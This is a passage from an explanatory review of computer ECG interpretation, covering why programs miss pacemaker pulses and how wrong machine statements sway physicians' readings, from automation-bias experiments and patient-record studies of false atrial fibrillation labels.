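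A dual-chamber pacemaker has a wire in the atrium and another in the ventricle, and its behaviour can change from beat to beat. If neither chamber beats on its own, it paces both and leaves two spikes on the ECG. If the sinus node fires, the device senses the natural P wave and paces only the ventricle. Some newer devices pace both ventricles. A full rhythm statement therefore has to name the paced chambers and the underlying atrial rhythm, since a patient with ventricular pacing may have sinus rhythm or atrial fibrillation.

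### How a program loses the pulse

Conventional ECG processing suits waves that last tens of milliseconds. At 500 readings a second, the readings are 2 milliseconds apart, so a pacemaker pulse lasting half a millisecond has a one-in-four chance of coinciding with one. At 1,000 readings a second, the chance is one in two. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement by the main American cardiology societies, concluded that ordinary processing at these rates cannot detect the pulses reliably.

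Filtering makes the pulse harder to recognise, because it flattens so short a signal even more than it flattens the peaks of the QRS complex. With a simple filter of cutoff frequency f, a pulse of duration t reaches only this fraction of its true height:

1 − e^(−2πft)

A simple low-pass filter with a cutoff of 150 Hz, the minimum that the 2007 statement accepts for adults, reduces a half-millisecond pacing pulse to 38% of its original height. A 40 Hz cutoff, which is used to steady a noisy tracing, reduces it to 12%, so a 1-millivolt pulse would appear about as tall as a P wave. The filters in real machines are more elaborate, but they also reduce the pulse's height.

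Many pulses are also small to begin with. In older pacemakers, current flowed from the tip of the wire back to the metal case below the collarbone, and electrodes on the skin picked up a tall spike. A modern bipolar wire has both contacts near its tip, so the current travels only a short way inside the heart. Kligfield and colleagues warned that these pulses are often too small to recognise on a standard ECG.

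Manufacturers capture short pulses by oversampling, which means reading the input signal much faster than the later analysis needs. Newer converters take 10,000 to 15,000 readings a second, enough for five to seven within a half-millisecond pulse. Zarar and Garudadri, in *Digital Pacer Detection in Diagnostic Grade ECG*, put the necessary rate at 4,000 to 16,000 a second and noted that sending so much data drains a wireless sensor's battery. Petrutiu, Sahakian and colleagues, in *High resolution electrocardiography optimised for recording pulses from electronic pacemakers*, used 75,000 a second to record 42 patients, each at three pulse settings.

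A more sensitive detector also picks up more signals that are not pacemaker pulses. Muscle activity, electrical interference and devices implanted in the nervous system can put sharp spikes on a tracing. Lall, Zhang and Chen (2012), in *Performance challenges in ECG pacemaker pulse detection systems*, argued that designers have to improve detection and artefact rejection together, because some pulse shapes and paced rhythms already require much more complex software.

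Undetected pacemaker pulses can cause further errors. Zarar and Garudadri point out that beat detectors, which look for steep slopes, mistake pulses for the peaks of QRS complexes, causing errors in every later step that relies on dividing the signal into beats.

The 2007 statement recommended oversampling by a significant multiple and asked manufacturers to keep improving their detection software. It advised against enlarging small pulses on the tracing, because this would distort the recording. Instead, it recommended marking detected pulses in one row of the printout to help the reader identify atrial, ventricular and biventricular pacing. This row would also let a physician compare each detected pulse with the waves that follow it.

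The statement also asked manufacturers to preserve pacemaker pulses during storage and retrieval. Compression alters short signals more than smooth ones, and Kligfield and colleagues noted that an archived tracing may differ from the one printed at the bedside. An overreader using the archived tracing may therefore see a fainter spike than the first reader saw, or none.

### Three in four statements needed revision

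Poon and colleagues' sample included 343 tracings with pacemaker activity (8.0%). According to NewYork-Presbyterian, physicians had to revise the rhythm statement on 258 of them (75.2%). These 258 accounted for 45.7% of all rhythm errors in the study.

*Computer often fails to diagnose atrial fibrillation in ventricular paced rhythm* (2019), a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, reprints the paper's breakdown of the revisions, some of which were minor. The program recognised dual-chamber pacing in only 73 of 260 cases. For the others it usually printed only "ventricular pacing", which Poon and colleagues considered a relatively minor mistake. More seriously, it failed to name an evident underlying rhythm on 138 tracings (40.2%) and missed the pacemaker completely on 35 (10.2%). Counting only these two errors, the program failed on between 40% and 50% of paced tracings, depending on how many had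 both.

In the other 223 revised tracings, the program had detected some pacing but got something else wrong. Paul Kligfield, the study's senior author, told NewYork-Presbyterian in 2005 that the main problem was failure to recognise the modern pacemaker signal, and that the program sometimes misinterpreted the rhythm even after detecting it. His explanation seems to conflict with this count, but the two are consistent if the program often detected the ventricular pulse and missed the atrial one, since it would then report a dual-chamber pacemaker as a ventricular one.

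*Electrocardiograms with pacemakers* (Guglin and Datwani, 2007) also compared computer readings of paced tracings with those of cardiologists. The cardiologists revised 61.3% of the readings, and the program missed the pacemaker in 18.4%. The revision rate was lower than in the New York study, but the rate of missed pacemakers was nearly twice as high. Differences in machines, patients or the threshold for a revision could explain this. In both studies, physicians had to change most of the statements.

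An overreader who knows these rates can treat any statement that mentions a pacemaker as unreliable and read the tracing from scratch. In the New York sample this would have applied to about one tracing in 14, a modest amount of work. The rule would not have helped with the 35 paced tracings, about one in 120, whose statements did not mention a pacemaker, because the overreader would have had to notice the spike without a prompt.

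### What a wrong statement can change

A program that misses a pacemaker applies its rules for natural beats to paced ones. Guglin and Datwani found that this error led to reports of infarctions in various parts of the heart. Scarred muscle produces no voltage, so an old infarction usually appears as a QRS complex that starts with a downward wave in the leads facing the scar. A paced beat starts at the tip of the pacemaker wire and can travel away from the same leads, which produces a similar downward wave even when the muscle is healthy. A physician who accepts the false report might order tests for coronary disease, prescribe drugs to prevent another heart attack or postpone an operation.

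Kraik and colleagues reproduce two other examples from their Polish patients. In a 69-year-old man, the machine reported a paced rhythm as complete left bundle branch block with a suspected abnormal atrial rhythm. In an 85-year-old man, it reported dual-chamber pacing as atrial flutter with right bundle branch block. (The article's text gives atrial fibrillation instead of flutter.) A false diagnosis of atrial flutter or fibrillation could lead a physician to prescribe an unnecessary blood thinner, which carries a risk of bleeding.

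The opposite error, missing atrial fibrillation beneath the pacing, can leave a patient unprotected against stroke. If few impulses from the fibrillating atria reach the ventricles, the pacemaker takes over and produces a regular beat, so the usual irregularity disappears. The only remaining clue is the absence of P waves from a baseline that may be noisy. According to the post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, many conventional programs do not attempt an atrial diagnosis when they detect ventricular pacing.

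The post describes an elderly patient who arrived 24 hours after the onset of a massive stroke. The program reported atrial and ventricular pacing, but the tracing had no atrial spikes, and the patient was in atrial fibrillation. Later that day the patient's own impulses reached the ventricles fast enough to replace the pacing, and the irregular rhythm was obvious. Two earlier tracings were on file, and neither report mentioned atrial fibrillation. The program and the overreading physician had both reported an atrial pacer on one tracing and, on the other, ventricular pacing with too much artefact for an easy interpretation.

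The post attributes the stroke to the undiagnosed fibrillation. This is plausible, but it is a single case interpreted after the outcome was known, and the post describes the fibrillation on one of the earlier tracings only as probable. A commenter added that the artefact made these tracings very difficult to assess. The case does show a wrong computer interpretation that was not corrected at overread and entered the patient's file.

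The program may not have been the only cause of the overreader's error. K. Wang, who commented on the case, wrote that physicians who see a QRS complex after every spike tend to conclude that the pacemaker works normally and stop reading. Wang advised looking for atrial activity in lead V1 because atrial fibrillation carries the same risk of clots with a pacemaker as without one. If the program prints only "ventricular pacing", a physician with this habit will see no disagreement, because both have left out the atrial rhythm. *Atrial fibrillation in ventricular-paced rhythm* (2014), a study from Belfast, is subtitled "under-recognised, underdiagnosed and potentially dangerous".

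Omitting the underlying rhythm does not always matter. Poon and colleagues' program failed to name it on 138 tracings, including some from patients in sinus rhythm and some from patients in atrial fibrillation. If the atria beat normally, the omission will rarely change treatment.

### Little measurement since 2007

The two hospital counts date from 2005 and 2007, and no later count for commercial programs was found. In 2005, Kligfield said the manufacturer was redesigning its hardware and software to recognise pacemakers better, so the old error rates may overstate the problem today. Smulyan (2018) still listed pacemakers among the findings that computers get wrong, sometimes critically. Katoh and colleagues named missed pacing spikes as a cause of wrong machine diagnoses, though an infrequent one at medical check-ups, where few people are likely to have a pacemaker. Kraik and colleagues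 included pacing in their arrhythmia category but did not report a separate rate for it.

Developers have published much better figures for detecting pulses. In 2002, *A software-based pacemaker pulse detection and paced rhythm classification algorithm* reported a test on 13,155 tracings, 2,190 of them paced, in which the software identified paced tracings with 97.2% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It missed about 61 of the paced tracings, and at the miss rate found in New York it would have missed 223. But the developers assembled the test tracings themselves, and these two figures measure only how well the software detected whether any pacing was present, which is the easiest part of the statement.

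*A Real-time Digital Pacemaker Pulse Detection Algorithm* (2021) reports that its software found more than 99% of 310,519 pulses from 162 patients, and that more than 99% of its detections were real. Patients had about 1,900 pulses each on average, so the software could miss every pulse in one patient with a very small signal and still exceed 99%. These figures don't show how many patients get a correct rhythm statement, which a hospital needs to know.

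Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, have not yet solved this problem. In 2021, *Pacing Electrocardiogram Detection With Memory-Based Autoencoder and Metric Learning* noted that few methods addressed paced tracings and that most work treated pacing as one abnormality among many. Watanabe, Sobue and Takeda, in *Cardiac Rhythm Classification in 12‐Lead Electrocardiograms Using a Deep Neural Network*, trained a network on 540 tracings. In their internal test, it detected 79% of the paced rhythms, and 82% of its paced labels were correct. They turned each tracing into an image and reduced its width from 5,000 points to 512, or about one point for every 20 milliseconds. At that resolution, the network almost certainly could not detect the pacemaker's pulses and probably relied on the wide beats.

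Another group trained a network specifically to find atrial fibrillation during pacing. *Finetuning enables Atrial Fibrillation Detection in 12-Lead Electrocardiograms with Active Pacing* reports an area under the curve of 0.899 on the validation set, so the network scored a tracing with atrial fibrillation higher than one without it in about 90% of random pairs. The developers had very few paced tracings to train on, and the area under the curve does not show how many patients with atrial fibrillation a hospital would miss at a given threshold.

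Evidence on how pacing affects networks built for other diagnoses is mixed. *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms* tested networks on tracings from 14 hospitals and found that excluding patients with pacemakers and similar devices raised the average area under the curve by only 0.25%. Patients without devices probably dominate that average, so it could hide poor results on paced tracings. Performance on atrioventricular block fell when these patients were excluded. Many people receive a pacemaker because of this block, so a network can score well on it by recognising the pacemaker. A different network, tested on the public hospital archive MIMIC-IV, had a sensitivity of 63% in patients without pacemakers and 42% in patients with them.

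## Experiments on readers who see the machine's statement

Whether a program's error affects the patient's care depends on what the reader does with the printout. Researchers have tested how machine statements influence readers by giving doctors ECGs with and without them and comparing the doctors' answers. Some experiments deliberately included wrong statements to see how many readers would accept them.

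### Reading without help

Readers can correct only the errors they recognise, so it matters how well they read an ECG unaided. *Accuracy of Physicians’ Electrocardiogram Interpretations* (Cook, Oh and Pusic, 2020) pooled 78 studies that tested physicians and medical students, with more than 10,000 participants according to NEJM Journal Watch. Median accuracy was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents (doctors in specialist training), 69% for practising physicians, and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology trainees.

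*Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* reports that scores ranged from 4% to 95% across studies. Part of the spread comes from the tests. According to Smith (2020) in *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?*, most researchers made up their own test, usually of about ten questions, and no standard set of tracings exists. Teaching also matters. Across all levels, the median score rose from 54% before training to 67% after. Emergency and critical care residents in Addis Ababa averaged 29.4% on the 15 tracings in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, and 80.4% of them called their ECG classes insufficient.

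When Willems and colleagues tested cardiologists and programs on the same tracings, the median cardiologist did better than the median program. Shah and Rubin's program scored 88% on rhythm, but five out of six tracings in that sample were in sinus rhythm, which is easy to read. A ten-question test probably contains a smaller share of easy tracings, so the 88% does not show that programs read better than cardiologists.

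Emergency physicians also disagree with cardiologists fairly often. In *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, senior emergency physicians interpreted 905 ECGs in real time, and a cardiologist then read each one using the same questionnaire. An ECG expert settled disagreements. The emergency physician's interpretation was similar to the final interpretation on 78% of the ECGs, but the two sides identified the same major abnormalities in only 66%.

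Physicians' unaided accuracy limits how many of the program's errors they can correct. Residents who read 56% of tracings correctly and ignored the printout would correct about 56% of the program's errors if those errors fell on tracings of average difficulty. The errors probably fall on harder tracings, since people also struggle with faint P waves and small pacemaker spikes.

### The average effect of a statement

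Most experiments have found that readers do better and work faster with a machine statement than without one. In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997) observed 22 cardiologists who each read 80 ECGs, made up of 40 clinically matched pairs. Only one tracing in each pair came with a computer interpretation, so the researchers could compare similar tracings without having anyone read the same one twice. With the interpretation, the cardiologists took 28% less time and agreed more closely with an expert benchmark, and their false-positive rate did not rise.

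That saving is much smaller than the 50 to 75% that Grauer and colleagues had cited in the 1980s. It would shorten a 97-second unaided reading to about 70 seconds. Brailer and colleagues also found that computer assistance was most accurate and saved the most time on ECGs with many unambiguous diagnoses, so cardiologists gained least on ambiguous tracings, where they might most want a second opinion.

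*The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions* (Hillson, Connelly and Liu, 1995) describes a randomised trial with 40 family physicians and general internists in and around Minneapolis. Each physician evaluated ten written cases with an ECG, and half the physicians also received the computer's report. Those with the report spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each tracing and agreed more often with the patient's actual diagnosis. Agreement improved most in two cases where the diagnosis was uncommon and the report mentioned it. Grauer and colleagues had hoped the computer would provide this kind of backup opinion. But physicians with the report were also more likely to make the diagnosis it gave when that diagnosis was wrong.

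Junior emergency doctors gained less from computer reports. In *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation*, Goodacre, Webster and Morris (2001) asked ten senior house officers (junior doctors) in a British accident and emergency department to interpret 50 ECGs each, half of them with a computer report. The doctors made major errors in 18.4% of their readings with the report and 22.4% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13), though a trial with ten doctors could also have missed a modest real benefit.

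In the same test, the program made a major error on only 2 of the 50 tracings (4%), less than a quarter of the rate that Goodacre and colleagues measured in doctors who had its reports. These doctors evidently overruled or overlooked many correct reports. An inexperienced reader may therefore err by accepting a wrong statement or by rejecting a right one, and a hospital that warns staff only about the first error may encourage the second.

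*Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023) is the largest and most recent of these experiments. Its 892 participants included medical students, nurses, residents, primary care physicians and cardiology trainees. Each person read 30 ECGs with a short clinical description, then read the same 30 again in random order with a computer report added. Accuracy improved by 15.1%, and reading time fell by 52 seconds per ECG. Medical students improved the most (19.9%) and cardiology trainees the least (10.9%).

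All participants read each tracing first without the program's report and then with it. Nobody read the tracings twice without a report, so the researchers could not separate the program's contribution from practice. The speed gain in particular probably came partly from familiarity. Brailer and colleagues' matched-pair design avoided this problem. Kashou has also received research funding from GE HealthCare, which sells ECG software and publicised the result in *The Future of Algorithms for ECG Interpretation*. According to the company, 71.8% of the participants had received five hours or less of ECG training, so the result mostly describes near-beginners.

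### When the statement is wrong

If most of the computer's statements are right, an average gain from showing them to readers can hide harm from the wrong ones. *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) examined the effects of right and wrong statements separately. Thirty internal medicine residents interpreted 23 ECGs, some with the computer's interpretation and some without.

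| | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the computer was right | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Accuracy where the computer was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |
| Agreement with the computer's wrong answer | 34.6% | 67.7% |

Seeing a correct computer statement raised residents' accuracy by 15.0 percentage points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.4. The drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.131): if wrong statements did no harm, about 13 in 100 such experiments would still show a difference at least this large. Agreement with the computer's wrong answer changed much more, rising from about a third of answers when residents worked unaided to about two-thirds when they could see the statement.

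Agreement with the wrong answer rose by 33 percentage points while accuracy fell by 8. Part of the explanation must be that the two measures count different things, because 67.7% agreement and 48.3% accuracy add up to more than 100%. A tracing can have several findings, so a resident could accept a wrong statement and still get the other findings right. Many residents who adopted the computer's mistake would also probably have made a different one without it, so adopting it did not lower their accuracy. It still weakens the physician's check, because a different mistake would at least create a disagreement with the program, which may prompt somebody to look again.

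A wrong statement can also change treatment without changing the physician's reading. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine a short written case of a patient with chest pain and her ECG. Each resident drew a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts had no computer interpretation, and others had an incorrect one suggesting an injury or infarction in the lower wall of the heart, with "ACUTE MI" (myocardial infarction) between rows of asterisks (reprinted in Little White Coats' *Article review*, 2010). The patient actually had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that can also raise the ST segment, and her coronary arteries were normal.

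The residents had to classify the ECG as diagnostic of ischaemia or infarction, nondiagnostic (the correct answer) or normal. Their classifications were much the same with and without the wrong statement (p = 0.62). But 30% of the residents who saw the wrong statement recommended urgent revascularisation, a procedure to reopen a blocked coronary artery, compared with 10% of the others. Among the 48 residents who misread the ECG as diagnostic, the shares were 54% and 25%. These last two percentages fit counts of 15 of 28 and 5 of 20, and a different choice by one resident would have made the difference between them non-significant.

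One possible reason is that the residents classified the ECG from the tracing but judged its urgency from the printout. Another is that the category was too broad to show the effect. "Diagnostic of ischemia or infarct" covers both a mild shortage of blood and an artery that needs opening within the hour, so a resident whom the statement moved from the first idea to the second would still have chosen the same category. In either case, as Southern and Arnsten concluded, a study that records only what physicians read on the ECG will underestimate the harm from wrong statements. Their experiment used a single tracing with an unusually emphatic statement, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a subtler error such as a missed P wave.

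### How many wrong proposals readers accepted

A much larger test of wrong statements took place at the University Hospital in Brno in the Czech Republic. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues had 30 fellows (doctors in advanced specialist training) read the same 100 ECGs three times. Half were in cardiology and half in other specialties, such as oncology and gastroenterology, and they were on average in their third year after qualifying. The ECGs covered a wide range of findings, including 12 with atrial fibrillation or flutter, 8 with a paced rhythm and 11 that were normal. Three experienced cardiologists had agreed on the correct diagnoses.

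In one round, the fellows wrote their own diagnoses without help. In another, each tracing came with a single proposal, which they could confirm or replace with a different diagnosis. The researchers deliberately made half of these proposals wrong. Half the fellows did the unaided round first, and the other half started with the single proposals. In the last round, the fellows chose from four proposals for each tracing, one of them correct. The rounds were four weeks apart. The fellows received no feedback and made 9,000 readings in all.

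When the single proposal was right, the cardiology fellows accepted it 89.6% of the time and the others 87.5%, and the gap in accuracy between the two groups practically disappeared (p = 0.801). When it was wrong, the cardiology fellows did better, accepting it 30.7% of the time compared with 42.3% for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

Some fellows who accepted a wrong proposal would have made the same mistake without it, as happened in a third of the unaided answers in Tsai's experiment. A fellow who rejects a wrong proposal may still give another wrong diagnosis.

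Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the same 9,000 readings in *Automation bias in medicine* and reported that accuracy dropped by 43.20% for the cardiology fellows and 58.95% for the others when they saw an incorrect diagnosis. The earlier analysis suggests that these drops are not measured from the accuracy of readers working alone.

Novotny and colleagues reported odds ratios for a correct reading of 1.40 for a tracing with no proposal, 10.87 for one with a right proposal and 4.43 for one with four proposals. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. They listed no ratio for a wrong proposal, so that must be the condition against which they measured the others. Fellows accepted right proposals about 88.6% of the time, which implies odds of about 7.7 to 1. Dividing those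 odds by 10.87 gives the odds with a wrong proposal, and multiplying the result by 1.40 or 4.43 gives the odds with no proposal or with four.

| What the fellow saw | Odds of a correct reading | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One right proposal | 7.7 | 89% |
| Four proposals, one of them right | 3.2 | 76% |
| No proposal | 1.0 | 50% |
| One wrong proposal | 0.71 | 42% |

These accuracies are estimates, because the researchers adjusted the odds ratios for experience, specialty and confidence. Accuracy falls by about 8 points from no proposal to a wrong one, close to the 8.4 that Tsai and colleagues measured. It falls by about 47 points from a right proposal to a wrong one, which is between the drops of 43% and 59% that Bond and colleagues reported. Those drops therefore almost certainly compare readers who had right advice with readers who had wrong advice. Most of the difference comes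 from the benefit of having a right proposal.

With this starting point, Bond's figures also suggest that the cardiology fellows corrected roughly half of the wrong proposals and the others about a third. The estimates are about 46% and 29% if the drops are percentage points, and about 51% and 36% if they are proportions of the starting accuracy. The readers had no time limit and saw as many wrong proposals as right ones.

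### Confidence and experience

The Czech fellows rated their confidence in each reading from 1 to 10, but the ratings were a poor guide to whether they were right. When they had no proposal, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.21 for both groups, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With wrong proposals, it fell to 0.12 for the cardiology fellows and 0.15 for the others. The cardiology fellows also remained the more confident group when their readings were dangerously wrong, meaning that the errors could have led to harmful treatment or to urgent treatment being withheld.

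Readers were somewhat less confident when the machine's proposal was wrong. Cardiology fellows who read a tracing correctly rated their confidence at 8.40 on average when the proposal was right and 7.76 when it was wrong. The drop was too small and too uneven to be useful. Bond and colleagues trained a decision tree, a simple form of machine learning, to predict from a reader's confidence, age, experience and specialty whether a reading was accurate. It was correct 64.67% of the time, only 6.56 percentage points better than always guessing the most common outcome. If a department relied on readers to flag their own uncertain readings for a second look, it would miss many errors.

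Experience may offer more protection, though the evidence is thin. EMOttawa Blog's *Computer Based ECG Interpretation* (2021), written for emergency physicians, calls the studies small and varied but describes a trend in which the computer makes experienced readers much better and sometimes misleads novices. Brailer and colleagues' cardiologists fit this trend, gaining accuracy and speed without more false positives. In Brno, fellows outside cardiology had 26% lower odds of a correct reading than cardiology fellows, while each extra month of experience raised the odds by only about 1%.

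None of these experiments tested experienced cardiologists, who do most overreads, with planted wrong statements. Novotny and colleagues wrote that repeating their study with consultants (senior specialists) would be informative but that staffing made it impossible. The acceptance rates of 31% and 42% therefore come from doctors who are more likely to be first readers. An overreader with twenty years' practice might accept far fewer wrong statements, though one with a long queue might accept more.

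### How often a program can be wrong and still help

Tsai's figures allow a rough calculation of when a machine statement does more good than harm. If a share w of the statements is wrong, the average change in a reader's accuracy, in percentage points, is

15.0 × (1 − w) − 8.4 × w = 15.0 − 23.4w.

The result is zero when w is 15.0/23.4, or about 64%, so by this estimate a statement helps the average resident unless nearly two out of three are wrong. With the 13.2% of rhythm statements that experts revised in Poon and colleagues' study, the gain would be about 12 points. With the 39.5% error rate that Kraik and colleagues found in Poland, it would be about 6. The rate exceeds 64% only for the paced tracings in New York, where physicians revised 75.2% of the statements, and many of those revisions were minor.

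The Brno experiment had a similar result. The fellows' average accuracy rose significantly compared with reading alone, even though half of the single proposals were wrong. The break-even point there, calculated from the approximate accuracies in the table above, is about 82%. It is higher partly because the design let fellows confirm a right proposal without writing anything.

The break-even point depends on the reader's skill, however. Tsai's residents got 46.9% of the answers wrong when they lacked the right statement. The 15-point gain from seeing it equals about 32% of those wrong answers, and the 8.4-point loss from a wrong statement equals about 15% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. If the same proportions held for a reader who is right 75% of the time unaided, like the median cardiologist in the meta-analysis, a right statement would add 8 points and a wrong one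 would subtract 11. The break-even point would then fall to about 42%, and for a reader who is right 90% of the time it would fall to about 19%. Cardiologists are probably harder to mislead than residents, which would raise these break-even points, but nobody has measured by how much.

The sum also gives every error the same weight, whether it is a missed heart attack or a wrong description of an extra beat, so a program could pass the test even if a few of its errors were disastrous. It uses a loss of 8.4 points, although the experiment could not exclude a loss of zero or one twice as large. It also leaves out effects on treatment like those that Southern and Arnsten found.

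Another assumption is that readers react to a wrong statement in the same way however often the program is wrong. But people adjust their trust in a tool as they use it, and Bittencourt (2025), in *Automation Bias and AI in Medicine*, argues that more accurate tools may increase overreliance. A physician who has seen 50 correct statements in a row is probably less alert to the next one than a fellow in Brno who met a wrong proposal on every other tracing. If so, the loss per wrong statement grows as wrong statements become rarer. Readers could still do better on average with the more accurate program, but they would find its remaining errors harder to catch.

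The calculation compares readers who have the statement with readers who do not, but a hospital deciding whether to keep the overread needs to compare the program alone with the program plus a reader. If the program were wrong on 100 of 1,000 findings and Tsai's residents checked them all, they would correct about 48 of the 100 wrong findings. They would also turn about 287 of the 900 right ones into errors, since they got 31.9% wrong even when the statement was right. The final reports would contain about 661 correct findings, compared with 900 if nobody had checked the printout. At these rates, the residents' check would improve on the program only if more than 40% of its statements were wrong. With the Brno fellows' approximate rates, the threshold is about 21%.

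Goodacre's results point in the same direction: junior doctors who had the program's reports made over four times as many major errors as the program. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the readers in all these experiments, because they had to give their own interpretation. An overreader edits existing text, so a correct finding stays in the report unless the overreader deletes it. Editing should therefore spoil fewer correct findings than the arithmetic suggests. Still, the arithmetic shows that a check by someone who reads less accurately than the program can make reports worse, even if that person corrects half of its mistakes.

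### Four proposals instead of one

Almost all ECG machines print one interpretation. Novotny and colleagues suggested that machines offer several, because the fellows in their experiment did much better with four proposals than with a single wrong one. On the approximate figures above, the fellows' accuracy was about 76% with four proposals, 42% with a single wrong one and 50% with none. They also did better with four proposals than with single proposals overall, half of which were wrong.

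The researchers attributed this to anchoring. A reader given one proposal can agree with it, but a reader given four has to compare them with the tracing and find reasons to reject three, which takes slower, more deliberate reasoning. The data on readers' confidence offer modest support for this explanation. The cardiology fellows' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with four proposals (correlation 0.23) than with none (0.21), but the other fellows' confidence matched theirs slightly worse (0.18 compared with 0.21).

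Part of the gain has a simpler explanation. The last round was a multiple-choice test, because one of the four proposals was always right and the fellows knew that they had to select one. Fellows who knew half of the diagnoses and guessed the rest at random would have got a quarter of those guesses right, raising their score from 50% to 62.5%. That is nearly half of the estimated rise to 76%. Many fellows could also have ruled out one or two proposals before guessing, and seeing the right diagnosis may have reminded some of them of a condition they had not considered.

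The final condition came last for every fellow. By then each had read every tracing twice, and Novotny and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully rule out some self-training, though the four-week gaps and the lack of feedback make a large practice effect less likely. They also acknowledged that an automatic system would not always include the right diagnosis among its proposals. They did not test what happens when all four suggestions are wrong. This might be worse than a single wrong suggestion, since a reader could easily assume that a list of that length must contain the answer.

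In *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation*, Cairns, Bond and colleagues (2017) ran a more realistic test by having a working algorithm generate the suggestions. Accuracy reached 70% when the algorithm made seven suggestions, but the improvement over ordinary reading was not statistically significant. Offering several suggestions is still a plausible approach, and a manufacturer could test it cheaply. A fair trial would take the suggestions from a commercial program, errors included, and compare them with that program's single statement on the same tracings.

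Considering several proposals also takes time. A first reader in an emergency department has to decide quickly and may well read only the first item on a list. The Brno fellows had no time limit and the researchers did not time them, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit would remain under time pressure.

### How the tests differ from hospital work

Half of the machine statements in the Brno experiment were wrong, an unusually high share, and the researchers invented the wrong ones. Both choices probably made the errors easier to catch. Readers who see many wrong statements learn to distrust them, and an invented error may not fit the tracing as well as a real program's mistake does. When a program reports atrial fibrillation in a patient with premature beats and small P waves, the beats really are irregular and the P waves are hard to see, so a reader who checks quickly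 will find some evidence for the wrong answer.

The fellows in Brno also had no information about the patient, and how much this matters depends on the type of finding. *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation* tested medical students and residents with and without a short case description. The description improved accuracy slightly overall, and the residents gained the most. For arrhythmias, though, residents and senior students improved by only 3 percentage points, and junior students did not improve. Knowing about the patient seems to help more with abnormal wave shapes, where chest pain can help the reader interpret a raised ST segment, than with rhythm, where the evidence is mostly on the tracing.

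These experiments may overstate how many first readers would act on a wrong statement, because the participants worked from written cases. They could not feel the pulse, ask about a pacemaker, record a second ECG or look for an old one, as a first reader can with a patient. Southern and Arnsten's residents ticked a box for urgent revascularisation at a teaching conference, whereas in a hospital a senior colleague would normally see the tracing before the procedure.

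The experiments come closer to the work of overreaders, who also seldom meet the patient. But they differ from overreading in their participants, workload and incentives. No participant had a queue of several hundred tracings or had to sign a report under their own name. Hillson and colleagues wrote in 1995 that researchers would need to evaluate the effects of computer reports in practice, where both the machine's text and the physician's final version often remain on file.

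## Patient records showing which machine errors were corrected

Researchers can compare the program's text and the physician's report with the notes on the patient's treatment. Most who do this start from a single machine statement. They collect every ECG that the program labelled "atrial fibrillation" and ask experienced readers to interpret the tracings again. They then check the records of patients whose tracings show another rhythm to see whether the treating physician accepted the wrong diagnosis and what happened next. Atrial fibrillation suits this method because programs report it falsely often enough to fill a sample, and because a physician who believes the report tends to do something that is recorded, such as prescribing a blood thinner.

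### From a wrong label to a wrong treatment

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients, all labeled as atrial fibrillation by a computer program. They found that the program was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%), which came from 382 patients (35%).

The second percentage is higher probably because patients who have atrial fibrillation tend to have more ECGs, most of which the program labels correctly. The 382 patients averaged about 1.2 wrong tracings each, while the other 703 could have averaged as many as 2.6 correct ones. Counting by tracing therefore makes the program look more accurate than it would to a physician meeting a patient for the first time, since about one in three patients with the label had received it wrongly at least once.

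The first reader, the physician who ordered the ECG, did not correct the error for 92 of the 382 patients, but did correct it for the other 76%. Bogun and colleagues then tracked the consequences of the uncorrected errors.

| | Patients | Share of the 382 wrongly labelled | Compared with the 92 uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader did not correct the error | 92 | 24% | 100% |
| Unnecessary further tests | 90 | 24% | 98% |
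| Inappropriate treatment, including antiarrhythmic drugs and blood thinners | 39 | 10% | 42% |
| Final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation | 43 | 11% | 47% |

The last column assumes that all the consequences fell on patients whose first reader had accepted the error, as Bogun and colleagues describe. On that assumption, nearly every patient with an uncorrected label had further tests, and 42% received a treatment they did not need, compared with 10% of all patients the program mislabeled.

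The 43 final diagnoses may have been the most lasting consequence. Paroxysmal atrial fibrillation comes and goes, so a patient who has it will often show sinus rhythm on the next ECG, as will a patient who never had it. A later normal tracing therefore seems to fit the diagnosis when it ought to raise doubts, and a physician can confidently remove the diagnosis only by going back to the original recording. In discussing their Swedish patients, Lindow and colleagues similarly noted that a diagnosis tends to persist, and that an old, incorrect one can influence treatment years later.

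Bogun and colleagues recommended teaching physicians to recognise atrial rhythms and the artefacts that imitate them. This training suits first readers who lack the skill to see the mistake, but it fits less well with the results when cardiologists were the readers.

### Cardiologists at the bedside and at the overread

Anh, Krishnan and Bogun returned to the same ECGs in *Accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation by cardiologists in the setting of incorrect computer analysis* (2006) and compared different kinds of reader. Cardiologists acting as first readers corrected 94% of the false diagnoses, and other first readers corrected 71%. Cardiologists doing the overread corrected 72%. The earlier paper's 76% falls between the two figures for first readers, as expected. If both papers counted errors in the same way, cardiologists were the first readers for roughly a fifth of the false diagnoses.

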